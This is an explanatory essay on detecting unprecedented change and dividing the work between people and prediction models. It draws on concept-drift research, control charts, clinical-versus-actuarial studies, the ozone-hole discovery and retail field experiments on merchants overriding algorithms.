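# Noticing and adapting to unprecedented change: dividing the work between people and machine-learning models

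## What counts as an unprecedented change, and why models trained on the past miss it

A machine-learning model is a computer program that makes predictions from past examples. Banks use these models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals use them to rank patients by risk, and shops use them to forecast sales. All of these uses depend on future cases resembling past ones. When the world changes in a way that nothing in the training data resembles, the model keeps applying the old pattern, and its errors persist until someone corrects it or retrains it on new data.

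People who work beside a model sometimes learn of such a change earlier because they read the news, talk to customers, or understand the process that produces the figures. Outside information is anything an expert knows that bears on the outcome but that the model does not receive. The expert can act on it through an override, which replaces or adjusts the model's input, forecast or decision. But people also override when nothing relevant has changed, and these false alarms do harm. Researchers have compared expert judgment with statistical formulas since the 1920s, when a sociologist tested a points score against the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on who would violate parole. The practical question today is who should notice a change, who should interpret it, who should respond, and when to retrain the model.

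### Four events that can look alike

Suppose a bus company forecasts the number of weekday passengers on one line from the weather, the day of the week and the school calendar. About 1,000 people ride on a normal weekday, and roughly 100 of them work at a factory near the last stop. One Tuesday, 850 people ride.

Perhaps a burst water main closed the road for the afternoon. That is a rare case in a stable world. Wednesday's passengers will behave as they always have, so the company should leave the model alone. Or the factory may have shut for its yearly maintenance week, a recurring change that a model can learn with enough history and the right calendar entry. If the factory has closed for good, and nothing like that has happened since the company began counting, the change is novel. Finally, the data feed may be faulty because a ticket reader broke, in which case everyone rode as usual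 and only the record is wrong.

A single low count is not enough to tell these apart, and they call for quite different action. Confusing a novel change with a fault is the worst mistake, because the remedy for a fault is to discard the odd readings, and in the case of the closed factory those readings are the only evidence of the change.

"Novel" here means absent from the training data. A once-a-decade strike is novel to a model trained on three years of counts, even if half the drivers remember the last one.

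### Concept drift and its types

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs, x, and the outcome it predicts, y. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, start from a wider definition that is common in the field, any change in the joint distribution P(x, y), and divide it into two types. In real drift, P(y | x) changes, so the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. In virtual drift, or covariate shift, only P(x) changes. A rainy spring causes virtual drift for the bus company, because there are more wet days than before but each still brings as many passengers as it used to. The factory's closure causes real drift, because a dry Tuesday in term time now brings fewer passengers.

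The model misses the closure because its inputs don't include whether the factory is open. In effect, it looks up past days with the same weather, weekday and school calendar and returns something close to their average, so days that match on those inputs get the same forecast before and after the closure.

Researchers also classify drifts by how they unfold over time. A sudden drift happens at one moment. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives two examples, the effect of COVID-19 on consumers and the quick failure of a piece of equipment. In a gradual drift, the old and new relations coexist for a while and a growing share of cases comes from the new one, as when a factory alternates between working weeks and idle weeks and the idle weeks become more frequent. An incremental drift passes through intermediate states with no clear before and after, as when a workforce shrinks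 by a few people a month. A recurrent drift brings back an earlier relation. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) illustrates it with public transport on working days and at weekends.

A sudden drift may or may not have happened before, and the difference matters for repair. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) explains that methods for recurring drift store old models and reuse one when its conditions return. When the change is novel, none of the stored models was built for the new conditions.

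Barboza and colleagues argue that neither scheme goes deep enough, because drifts with different causes can look the same in the data yet need different responses. They sort drifts by which part of the causal structure has changed. For example, a new tax that begins to influence demand for a product adds a cause. Or suppose doctors give a treatment mostly to severe cases, and nobody records severity. If the hospital starts to receive sicker patients, the treatment will look less effective in the records even though its effect hasn't changed. The observational data alone cannot establish that the effect is the same, but a physician who knows that a nearby clinic has begun sending over its worst cases can make a good guess that sicker patients explain the difference.

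### Why a statistical monitor must wait

Many organisations monitor a model with a rule that tracks its errors and raises an alarm when they look abnormal. The time between a change and the alarm is the detection delay. Any rule that uses only the figures will have some delay, because figures also vary by chance and a rule that reacted to every unusual figure would often raise false alarms.

A standard example is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, builds it up in steps. Adding up all deviations from the normal level does not work, since the total wanders further and further from zero even when nothing has happened. So the chart subtracts a small allowance k from each deviation, which pulls the total down in normal times, and resets the total to zero whenever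 it turns negative:

new total = max(0, old total + deviation − k)

The chart signals when the total passes a threshold h. Deviations, k and h are all measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of chance variation. The best k is half the shift one wants to detect.

Suppose the bus line's standard deviation is 100 passengers, k is 0.5 and h is 5, and the chart is set to detect a fall. A day with 880 passengers is 1.2 standard deviations below normal and adds 0.7 to the total. A day with 960 is 0.4 below and subtracts 0.1. After the factory closes, the average day has 900 passengers, one standard deviation below normal, and adds 0.5, so the total reaches 5 in about ten days.

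The published tables agree with the rough sum. SAS, a statistical software company, gives these averages for a two-sided chart, one that watches for rises and falls together, with k at 0.5:

| Threshold h | Observations between false alarms | Observations to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Observations to detect a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| 5 | 465 | 10.4 | 38.0 |
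| 6 | 1,277 | 12.4 | 51.3 |

For a threshold of 5, JMP, another statistics package, also gives 465.44 and 10.38. An approximation formula in Bourazas's lectures gives about 469 and 10.3, which supports these figures. They apply to the two-sided chart; a chart that detects changes in only one direction goes about 931 observations between false alarms.

For the bus company, these settings mean a false alarm every 465 working days, a little under two years, and a delay of ten working days, or two weeks. Most managers would accept that. With a monthly series, the same settings mean a false alarm every 39 years and a delay of ten months. A cleverer rule would not shorten the wait by much. Bourazas cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that, among all charts with the same rate of false alarms, the CUSUM with k at half the shift detects a shift of that size soonest.

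Detecting change is usually harder in practice than in the table. The calculations assume that each observation is independent of the one before, which is untrue of many series. In Bourazas's example, a one-sided chart designed to run for 200 observations between false alarms runs for only 38 when neighbouring values are moderately correlated. The usual remedy is to model the correlation first and chart what is left over. Outcomes may also arrive late. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that detecting real drift typically requires labelled data, meaning cases whose outcome is already known. A lender that learns after a year whether a borrower has defaulted must add that year to the chart's own delay.

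A model also needs time to adjust after conditions change. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calculates how quickly a continuously updated estimate adjusts to a sudden drift if old data lose weight at a constant rate. When each observation keeps 99% of its weight at every step, half of the estimate still reflects the old conditions 69 observations later. A model that uses only the latest W observations stops using data from the old conditions after exactly W steps.

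A manager who reads in the local paper that the factory will close at the end of the month can lower the forecast before buses start running empty. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning* argues similarly that when an organisation changes how it defines the thing it predicts, there is no reason to infer the change from later observations if someone already knows about it. The size of the effect is still uncertain, because the newspaper gives the number of jobs and not the number of bus passengers. Many local news stories also have no effect on passenger numbers.

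### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl posed this problem in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared clinicians' judgment with actuarial rules, formulas that predict from the rates of past outcomes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the book's best-known example. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday Glotz has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, while the table still gives 90%. Psychologists have since used "broken-leg cue" for a rare, decisive fact about a case that a person can see but the model's inputs leave out.

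Glotz's broken leg is a rare exception in a stable world, and the table will be accurate again once the leg heals. A novel change also involves information missing from the inputs, but it affects many cases at once and has no known end.

One can test a clinician's exceptions to the table by writing each one down when it is declared and later counting how often they were right. Meehl did not conclude that the clinician should decide, and he advised ignoring the exceptions if they do worse than the table.

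Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the question in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They granted that a clinician who detects the rare fact can beat the formula, and that nobody can write every such fact into a formula in advance, because the possible interruptions are infinite. But they argued that people see too many of these exceptions, or "broken legs". *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* (Bishop and Trout, 2005) cites the experiments behind this claim. Researchers gave participants a formula, sometimes told them that it had outperformed experts, and let them depart from it when they saw fit. Participants typically found more exceptions than there were and ended up less accurate than the formula alone. Expertise usually made no difference.

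Giving people more information does not reliably improve their predictions either. Bishop and Trout report that selectors who read a file and then hold an unstructured interview predict worse than selectors who only read the file. They also describe Grove and Meehl's review of 136 studies in which clinicians had at least as much information as the formula used, and often more. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, about equal to the clinicians in 64, and worse in 8. Grove and Meehl attributed those 8 to chance and to the clinicians' extra data.

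Bishop and Trout allow one exception, for an expert whose theory has a proven record and gives a reason to depart from the formula. They expect even this advantage to be temporary, since someone can build what the expert knows into a better formula. Much the same ought to happen after a novel change, with a person making up for what the model misses until the model is updated.

They take a harder line on unfamiliar settings. Suppose a formula for predicting violence has beaten experts in every population where researchers have tried it, and a court in a new country wants to use it without a test. They argue that the formula is still the better choice, though neither it nor the experts may do well there. The argument is sound where the new setting resembles the old ones in whatever made the formula work. It doesn't cover the bus forecast after the factory closes, because the conditions that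 made the forecast work are gone.

### What averages reward

Recht's explanation for the long winning record of statistical rules is that the contest is rigged. Put all cases with the same recorded inputs into one group, and let q be the share of the group in which the event happens. Every case in the group must receive the same prediction p, because nothing on record distinguishes one from another. Under the Brier score, a common penalty equal to the squared gap between prediction and outcome, the group's average penalty is

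q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p equals q. The best prediction is the group's own rate, and a statistical rule estimates exactly that. With a different score the best prediction may be some other number, but it still depends only on q. Recht's name for this is metrical determinism: once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average, the measure has already picked the winner.

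A rare exception barely changes such a measure, as the example of Professor Glotz shows. On ordinary Fridays, the 90% forecast has an average penalty of 0.09. If a broken leg keeps Glotz at home on one Friday in 200, the penalty that evening is 0.81, nine times the ordinary average, but the average over all 200 Fridays rises only to 0.094.

The proof requires that the clinician and the formula have the same data, and that past rates carry over to the future. Novel change breaks the second requirement. Recht acknowledges that statistical rules go stale. Technology companies retrain theirs constantly, but medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Recht also says that if outcomes come to differ completely from past experience, neither the clinician nor the formula can predict them well. I agree when the clinician has only the same records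 as the formula, but this is too pessimistic when the clinician has also heard what happened.

The experiments may understate how well experts judge in their actual work. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a notebook page that its author has updated over two decades, contrasts these findings with a separate literature in which people judge well using simple rules of thumb under natural conditions. It offers three ways to reconcile the two without choosing among them.

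### When an override pays

The value of overrides depends on how often they help or hurt, and by how much. In an invented example, 2% of cases are real exceptions and the rest are ordinary. The expert catches 70% of the exceptions and gains 10 units each time, an average gain of 0.02 × 0.70 × 10 = 0.14 units per case over all cases. If the expert also raises a false alarm in 10% of ordinary cases and loses 2 units each time, the average loss is 0.98 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.196 units per case, so overrides lose 0.056 units per case overall. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the loss falls to 0.098 and overrides gain 0.042. They break even at a false-alarm rate of about 7%.

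Catching more exceptions helps little. An expert who caught every one but kept the 10% false-alarm rate would gain 0.004 units per case. Avoiding false alarms matters more because ordinary cases outnumber exceptions 49 to 1.

After a novel change, the same expert's overrides can produce a net gain. Suppose exceptions jump from 2% to 30% of cases until someone retrains the model, and the expert still catches 70% of them and raises false alarms in 10% of ordinary cases. The gain is now 0.30 × 0.70 × 10 = 2.1 and the loss is 0.70 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.14, for a net gain of 1.96 units per case. One case in the changed period therefore offsets the losses from 35 cases in the quiet period. A company that evaluates its experts over two quiet years will find that their overrides lose money, and it may withdraw permission to override shortly before it needs their overrides. Employers can measure how often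 overrides produce a net gain in practice, and some retailers have.

### Complementarity, and how often teams achieve it

A person and a model show complementarity when together they do better than the better of the two alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of loss, a measure of error over a set of cases:

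L(team) < min{ L(human), L(model) }

Beating the human alone is a weaker result, which researchers call augmentation. Ferrario and colleagues note that the definition can be checked only after the outcomes are known, and that it ignores the size of the gain and the effort behind it. They add that two poor judges can satisfy it by performing slightly better together, and that a team that passed the test last year may not pass it after the data have shifted.

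Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, connect the definition to broken legs. They consider yes-or-no judgments where the model is more accurate than the person and the final decision follows both whenever they agree. The team is then more accurate than the model if and only if more than half of the person's overrides are right. In the invented example above, one in six would be enough, because catching an exception there gains five times what a false alarm loses, whereas accuracy counts every error the same.

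They then examined seven clinical studies, several of which used a simulated AI system. Teams achieved complementarity in three. In the other four, the model was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians' overrides failed the test. The largest gain, nine percentage points, came from a study with only seven orthopaedists and twelve X-ray images.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions divided by the spread of the scores. On average, combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

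The average covers two opposite results. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person reduced accuracy (g = −0.54). One research team used the same design on different tasks and got both results. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance.

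Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the result is too pessimistic. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind it included conditions in which participants learned whether they had been right. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 trials. Results were somewhat better with feedback (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without), but both estimates are compatible with zero and no study had deliberately varied feedback. Someone who has used a forecasting system for years and seen where it fails has experience that participants in such a short experiment lack.

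The later update covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and draws almost entirely on new studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code the papers, and by late October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). They did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by a wider margin than before (g = −0.35), though only 171 effect sizes allow that comparison. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the data cannot establish that dividing the work caused the better results.

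An experiment on a fixed set of hotel reviews does not measure how soon anyone notices that the world has changed. The nearest evidence is a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, summarised in *Confirmation bias* (2025), which tested human-AI teams on three difficult tasks using examples unlike the model's training data. The teams did not outperform the AI alone. So a person needs to make different errors from the model's, even when a case is unfamiliar to the model. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found on real forecasting questions that current models do not naturally meet the conditions this requires, and that prompting them to err differently helped little. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) relays a sensible rule from earlier work that anyone combining a person with a model should first name what the person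 is supposed to add, such as information the model lacks or a different understanding of how the world works.

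## The Antarctic ozone hole: readings that software marked as suspect

For the bus company, the worst mistake was to blame a broken ticket reader when a factory had closed. Atmospheric scientists also had to decide whether a change was real or their instruments were faulty in the early 1980s, when readings from Antarctica and a satellite began to show far less ozone than anyone expected.

Ozone is a gas that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere. Scientists measure the amount overhead in Dobson units (DU). One unit is enough ozone to form a layer a hundredth of a millimetre thick at surface pressure and 0°C, and the global average is about 300. Since the late 1970s, much of the ozone over Antarctica has disappeared for some weeks each southern spring. Chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroys it.

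Scientists had expected CFCs to do some harm to the ozone layer, but not so quickly or over Antarctica. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who both worked on NASA's satellite measurements at the time, recall the consensus in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. Losses were expected to appear first at a height of about 40 km, where there is little ozone, and total ozone was expected to fall by about 1% a decade.

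### Low springs at Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, since 1956. Its observers used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. They wrote the dial readings on paper. Converting each reading into an ozone amount took ten minutes with log tables and a slide rule, and the stations took up to a dozen readings a day, so a backlog grew. In 1977 the survey hired Jonathan Shanklin, a young physicist, whose duties included clearing the backlog.

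Shanklin describes what happened next in *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*, an essay for the National Library of Scotland. The survey was preparing for an open day, and he wanted to reassure visitors that spray cans and Concorde were not harming the ozone layer. He compared that year's values with those from a decade earlier, expecting no difference, but the recent ones were lower.

Shanklin's boss, Joseph Farman, thought, with reason, that it might be a single odd year. In Norton's interview *Jon Shanklin* (1999), recorded for the American Institute of Physics, Shanklin explains that spring ozone over Antarctica had always varied from year to year because the polar air warms at a different date each year. An earlier analysis by Farman and a colleague had found that a trend would be easiest to see in autumn, and the autumn values looked normal.

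Ozone at Halley stayed low each spring, and in October 1983 it fell below 200 DU for the first time. Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether its satellite had recorded the same low values. Bhartia and McPeters found that the letter went to a NASA centre that measured ozone from balloons and rockets, where someone forwarded it to a colleague. No record shows that it reached the satellite team, which could not have answered anyway because it was processing its data nearly nine months late. In a comment on RealClimate, a climate-science blog, Shanklin says he sent another enquiry to the centre that collected ground readings for the satellite and got no reply.

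### How the satellite check worked

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had carried an ozone-mapping instrument since October 1978. The instrument recorded ultraviolet light scattered back from the Earth, and software calculated how much ozone would produce that light. According to Bhartia and McPeters, this kind of calculation is unstable unless it starts from a realistic profile of how ozone varies with height. The software therefore relied on 21 standard profiles, built largely from balloon and ground measurements, with total ozone between 200 and 650 Dobson units (DU). Far outside that range, it had no suitable profile and its results were unreliable.

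Because of this limit, the software's quality check flagged any reading below 180 DU as possibly wrong, but kept it.

Richard McPeters defended the threshold in a letter that the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). The instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and transmission errors or noise, which is worse when the sun is low, were bound to spoil some of them. Before 1983 nobody had reported a reliable value under 180 DU. Satellites had seen values near 200 over Antarctica since 1970, so a much higher threshold would have flagged readings nobody had special reason to doubt.

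A different weakness of the check was that it compared each reading with a fixed number, not with the same month in earlier years, so October ozone could fall from 300 DU to 190 over several years without being flagged. A chart of successive Octobers might have shown the decline sooner, but detection would still have been slow because the chart would have gained only one point a year. NASA's scientists also had little reason to trust a trend in these data. The instrument had deteriorated within a year of launch, and an international panel had judged it unfit to measure the small changes that the models predicted. The team did not find a correction until about 1983.

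### The wrong answer from the South Pole

When the software processed the October 1983 data in June or July 1984, the number of flags for low ozone jumped. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The team first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was designed to last one year and was in its sixth, but soon ruled that out.

The team then compared the satellite data with ground readings, as it usually did. The only Antarctic Dobson readings it could get were from the American station at the South Pole, which it had long trusted. The station had reported about 300 DU, a normal figure, while the satellite showed less than 180. The station's figures were wrong because its observers had measured at the wrong wavelengths from October to December 1983, but the scientists responsible did not publish a retraction until 1986.

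An example with invented numbers shows how much one bad comparison can mislead the team. Suppose they initially think a satellite fault is 50 times as likely as a real loss of ozone. Readings from the rest of the world look normal. If a real Antarctic loss would always leave those readings normal, but only one fault in ten would, the odds drop to 5 to 1 in favour of a fault. Then the South Pole station reports 300 DU. A working station would report that value if the satellite were faulty. If the loss is real, the station must be wrong, and a trusted station might be that far out one time in 20. The odds rise to 100 to 1 in favour of a fault. If the station had correctly reported a low value, a satellite fault could have explained the match only if both instruments had gone wrong in the same way. If the chance of that were 1 in 1,000, the odds would have been 200 to 1 in favour of a real loss.

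Halley's figures could have corrected the picture, but the British had not sent them to the world archive. In Norton's *Interview of Joseph Farman* (1999), Farman explains that the survey recalculated its values every few years as it learned more about its instruments, so he saw little point in circulating numbers that would change. He also admits that laziness played some part.

In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new readings directly to the NASA team, and they agreed with the satellite's measurements. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August. By Farman's account, the British mailed their paper to *Nature* on Christmas Eve. The two groups were therefore sure enough to go public within weeks of each other, but the British paper appeared first, in May 1985, three months before the conference.

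### How the legend of the deleted data began

Most people know a different version, in which NASA's software threw out the low readings as errors and the agency found them only when its scientists went back to the records after the British paper. Pukelsheim kept hearing this from fellow statisticians, who told it as a warning against automatic methods for suppressing outliers, but none could supply any facts. He found it in a 1987 German newspaper and wrote to the journalist, who had discarded her notes. Eventually he asked NASA. McPeters replied in April 1990 that a colleague who had not been working on the ozone data at the time had given a wrong answer when asked on a television programme why NASA was not first.

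McPeters had his team's reputation to protect, and some of those involved give different accounts. Shanklin still maintains in his essay that NASA failed to look at the data that its quality control rejected. Farman, in a British Library recording quoted by a reader on RealClimate, said that the software had flagged about 70% of that October's data without anyone being told, though he agreed that NASA had not deleted anything. Neither man worked at NASA, however, and the conference summary is strong evidence against their accounts. Its title refers to "anomalously small ozone densities" in October 1983 and 1984, and the team submitted it about five months before the British paper appeared.

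The legend still appears in teaching material. *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a chapter for schools from the Lawrence Hall of Science, says NASA instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

Oddly, the British were the ones who deleted readings. Shanklin spent much of his time correcting mistakes in the handwritten sheets, where observers had noted local time instead of universal time, or written 1020 instead of 980. He corrected an absurd value if one slip explained it, but dropped the reading if he had to assume three slips at once. This was sensible, and it depended on knowing how people misread that particular dial.

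The software was designed only to mark readings that might be wrong, and it did that. It gave the same flag to bad readings and to true ones outside the range it was designed for, so people had to decide which these were. They took several months, and spent most of that time waiting for a ground measurement they could trust.

### Ruling out an error

In Cambridge, Shanklin wrote up the decline in a short draft dated 2 November 1984. The draft did not convince Farman, who thought monthly averages were too crude for such a changeable season. On Sunday 11 November he called in their colleague Brian Gardiner, and they went back to the most reliable readings, those taken in direct sunlight, and the routine tests of the instrument.

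A fault and a real loss of ozone would leave different traces. The two interviews between them cover these possibilities:

| Possible error | What it would cause | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| General drift of the instrument | Low values in every season | Autumn values stayed close to normal |
| A seasonal effect, such as temperature | A seasonal pattern in tests with a standard lamp | No such pattern |
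| Winter cleaning of the optics | A jump in the lamp tests | No jump large enough to matter |
| A careless observer | Better values after a change of staff | Low values continued, though observers changed every two years |
| Poor alignment with the sun | Wrong values when the instrument points the wrong way | An effect of only a few DU |
| A fault in one instrument | Disagreement with a second one | The two agreed |

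The last row is weaker than it looks. Shanklin took a new instrument to Halley early in 1982 and ran it beside the old one for a fortnight. This was in summer, so the comparison could not rule out a fault that appeared only in spring. The survey had also planned to buy the new instrument largely so that it could bring instruments home in turn for overhaul. Farman remembered a whole year of parallel readings, but gave way when Norton told him what his colleagues had said. The new instrument did later record low spring ozone values itself.

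Farman became convinced when he compared ozone levels before and after the polar night, the months when the sun does not rise and good measurements are impossible. For about 18 years, the two levels had been much the same. Then ozone began to be lower after the polar night than before it, and it kept falling. The size of the loss also helped convince him. Shanklin trusted his calibrations only to within about 10%, but by 1984 spring ozone over Halley was down by about a third.

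Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, reported the fall in ozone and added that circulation in the lower stratosphere, which holds most of the ozone, had apparently not changed. They suggested a chemical cause involving chlorine. They were right about the chlorine, but other scientists later worked out the details of the reactions.

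### What the British team knew, and why it was slow

The 180 DU threshold reflected one fact about the past, that reliable readings had not gone lower, but Farman's group knew much more. In *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations* (1977), Farman had reviewed every reading since 1957, found inconsistencies in the instruments' calibration and recalculated the series, so he could say with some confidence that nothing similar had happened before. The group also had weather-balloon data from the same station and a strong motive to look for mistakes, because it was about to contradict the accepted models under its own name.

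Farman was better than Shanklin at establishing that the change was real, but his knowledge had also delayed the discovery. He knew that October readings were erratic and that theory suggested ozone loss would appear in the tropics, and both were good reasons to discount what Shanklin showed him. Shanklin, the newcomer who noticed the change, had no training in meteorology and no view about which season mattered. Shanklin thought the backlog had helped as well, since someone who processes each year's data as they arrive has less reason to compare them with figures from ten years earlier.

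The Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole* dates the start of the decline to the mid-1970s, about ten years before the paper. Shanklin recalled noticing low values in the late 1970s, whereas Farman thought he first heard of them in 1983, so the group took between one and about six years to be sure. Farman saw an advantage in having waited. A year or two earlier, the loss would have been smaller and the argument more confusing, but by 1984 nobody needed a statistical test to see the loss. Raising the threshold on a control chart involves the same trade-off, with fewer false alarms but later detection.

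### One success and no count of failures

People retell this story because the low readings turned out to be real. To estimate how often experts are right when they suspect a change, we would also need the cases where they were wrong, and hardly anyone writes those up.

Some earlier ozone findings are doubtful. In 1958 Dumont d'Urville, a French station in Antarctica, reported 110 to 120 Dobson units in September and October, as low as values in the ozone hole today. NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, notes that Dobson instruments elsewhere on the continent did not confirm these readings. Farman believed that the ozone trends other groups had announced before the hole appeared were probably mistakes.

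In 1984, before either the British or NASA had announced anything, the Japanese researcher Shigeru Chubachi presented unusually low ozone values from Syowa station at a conference. The low values were real, but they attracted little notice. According to a reader's comment on RealClimate, delegates told him to check his calibration. That was reasonable advice, and much the same as Farman had given Shanklin.

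A handful of remembered cases isn't enough to estimate how often people are right to overrule a model. That requires records of how thousands of such decisions turned out.

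## Retail planners who override demand forecasts

Retail chains have such records. A large chain forecasts sales of thousands of products in hundreds of shops, planners change some of the forecasts, and sales soon show which figure was closer. According to *Human judgment*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, most real forecasts start as software output, and people very often alter them. But not every company can trace these changes. Sroginis points out in a doctoral thesis on demand forecasting that planners typically make them outside the forecasting software, which makes their judgment hard to track and evaluate.

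### From a sales record to an order

An automated ordering system starts from past sales, which can understate what customers wanted. *InvEvolve* (2026), a paper on automated ordering rules, explains that a shop with empty shelves doesn't record the customers who leave with nothing:

recorded sales = min(demand, stock available)

If 45 people want wiper blades and the shop has 30, the sales record shows 30. Software that treats recorded sales as demand will forecast too little, and the shop may run out again.

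From the sales history, and often from prices, promotions and the weather, the software forecasts demand until the next delivery. It then sets a target for stock. In the standard method, which *Intertemporal Demand Allocation for Inventory Control in Online Marketplaces* (2026) describes, the target is the forecast plus a safety stock, a reserve in case the forecast is too low. The system orders whatever is missing:

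order = forecast + safety stock − stock on the shelf − stock on its way

Suppose the forecast is 40 blades and the safety stock is 15. With 22 blades on the shelf and 10 on a lorry, the system orders 23.

People can step in at any stage. A planner can correct the sales record for days when the shelf was empty. *Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (Petropoulos, 2018) lists several other points where people can intervene, from choosing and tuning the model to revising its forecast. Staff can also leave the forecast alone and change the order, which *Enriching demand forecasts with managerial information to improve inventory replenishment decisions* (Rekik, Glock and Syntetos, 2017) describes as the norm in industry. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, found that store managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it did not.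 Before any of this, someone has to decide which products each shop will stock.

The same knowledge can have different effects depending on where a planner applies it. A planner who expects 50 sales instead of 40 can raise the forecast, and the order rises to 33. Adding ten blades directly to the order gives the same result today, but the system's target stock is still 55, so it will subtract any unsold extra blades from the next order. If the system recommends that the shop stop selling wiper blades and the planner refuses, the shop keeps selling them, whatever the forecast.

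### Two experiments with opposite results

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested the effect of such overrides at a car-parts retailer. The retailer had built a tool that flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores. Its merchants, the head-office buyers who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of the suggestions, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an article from Kushwaha's employer, George Mason University. For 12 months the company followed the merchants' decisions in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

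Most of the products were old. For those new to the market, in their growth stage, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. George Mason University's explanation is convincing. While a car is under warranty, its owner goes to a dealership, which buys parts directly from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns which parts of a new model are in demand before the retailer has sold many, and the merchants talk to manufacturers all the time. These conversations give them outside information, since the tool has no sales history for the part and no access to what was said.

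The overall loss is less certain than the gain on new products. In most robustness checks, which repeat the analysis under different assumptions, the loss is significant only at the 10% level, the loosest threshold in common use. The growth-stage gain is significant at the 1% level in all of them.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found the opposite overall result at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could change the forecast that went into the inventory algorithm and the algorithm did the remaining calculations. The merchants' adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone.

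| | Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) | Kesavan and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | A decision to remove a product from a store | The demand forecast for a product |
| Products | More than 30,000, all flagged as weak | 17,476, weak and strong |
| What the researchers compared | Stores selling the same product | Products with and without merchants' adjustments |
| Effect of merchants on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |

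The two papers probably concern the same company. George Mason University reported that the researchers were planning further experiments with the first retailer, and the later paper has "automotive spare parts" among its keywords. However, neither paper's abstract names the firm.

### Whether the point of intervention explains the gap

After the first experiment, George Mason University suggested that merchants might choose which products to stock and let the algorithm distribute them among stores. The later experiment tried a similar division of labour, which should work better than a veto. A manufacturer can tell a merchant that a new brake sensor is starting to sell, but not which stores will sell it. By raising the forecast, the merchant can pass on what they know and leave the store-by-store calculation to the algorithm, whereas a veto replaces that calculation in one store.

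But the experiments also covered different products. In the first, the tool had recommended removing every product, so merchants could err only by keeping too much. The later experiment included the chain's best sellers. In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues split the products into ten equal groups by gross margin (the previous year's unit sales multiplied by the profit on each unit). Merchants' adjustments clearly raised profits in the top three groups. They lowered profits in three of the bottom four, though the evidence for one of those is weak, and had no clear effect in the rest.

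The top tenth of products produced 66% of the net gain. The top three tenths produced 107%, because adjustments to some of the other products lost money. Products that a tool flags as underperforming would presumably mostly be in the lower groups. If so, merchants might have lost money on them in the first experiment even if they had been adjusting forecasts.

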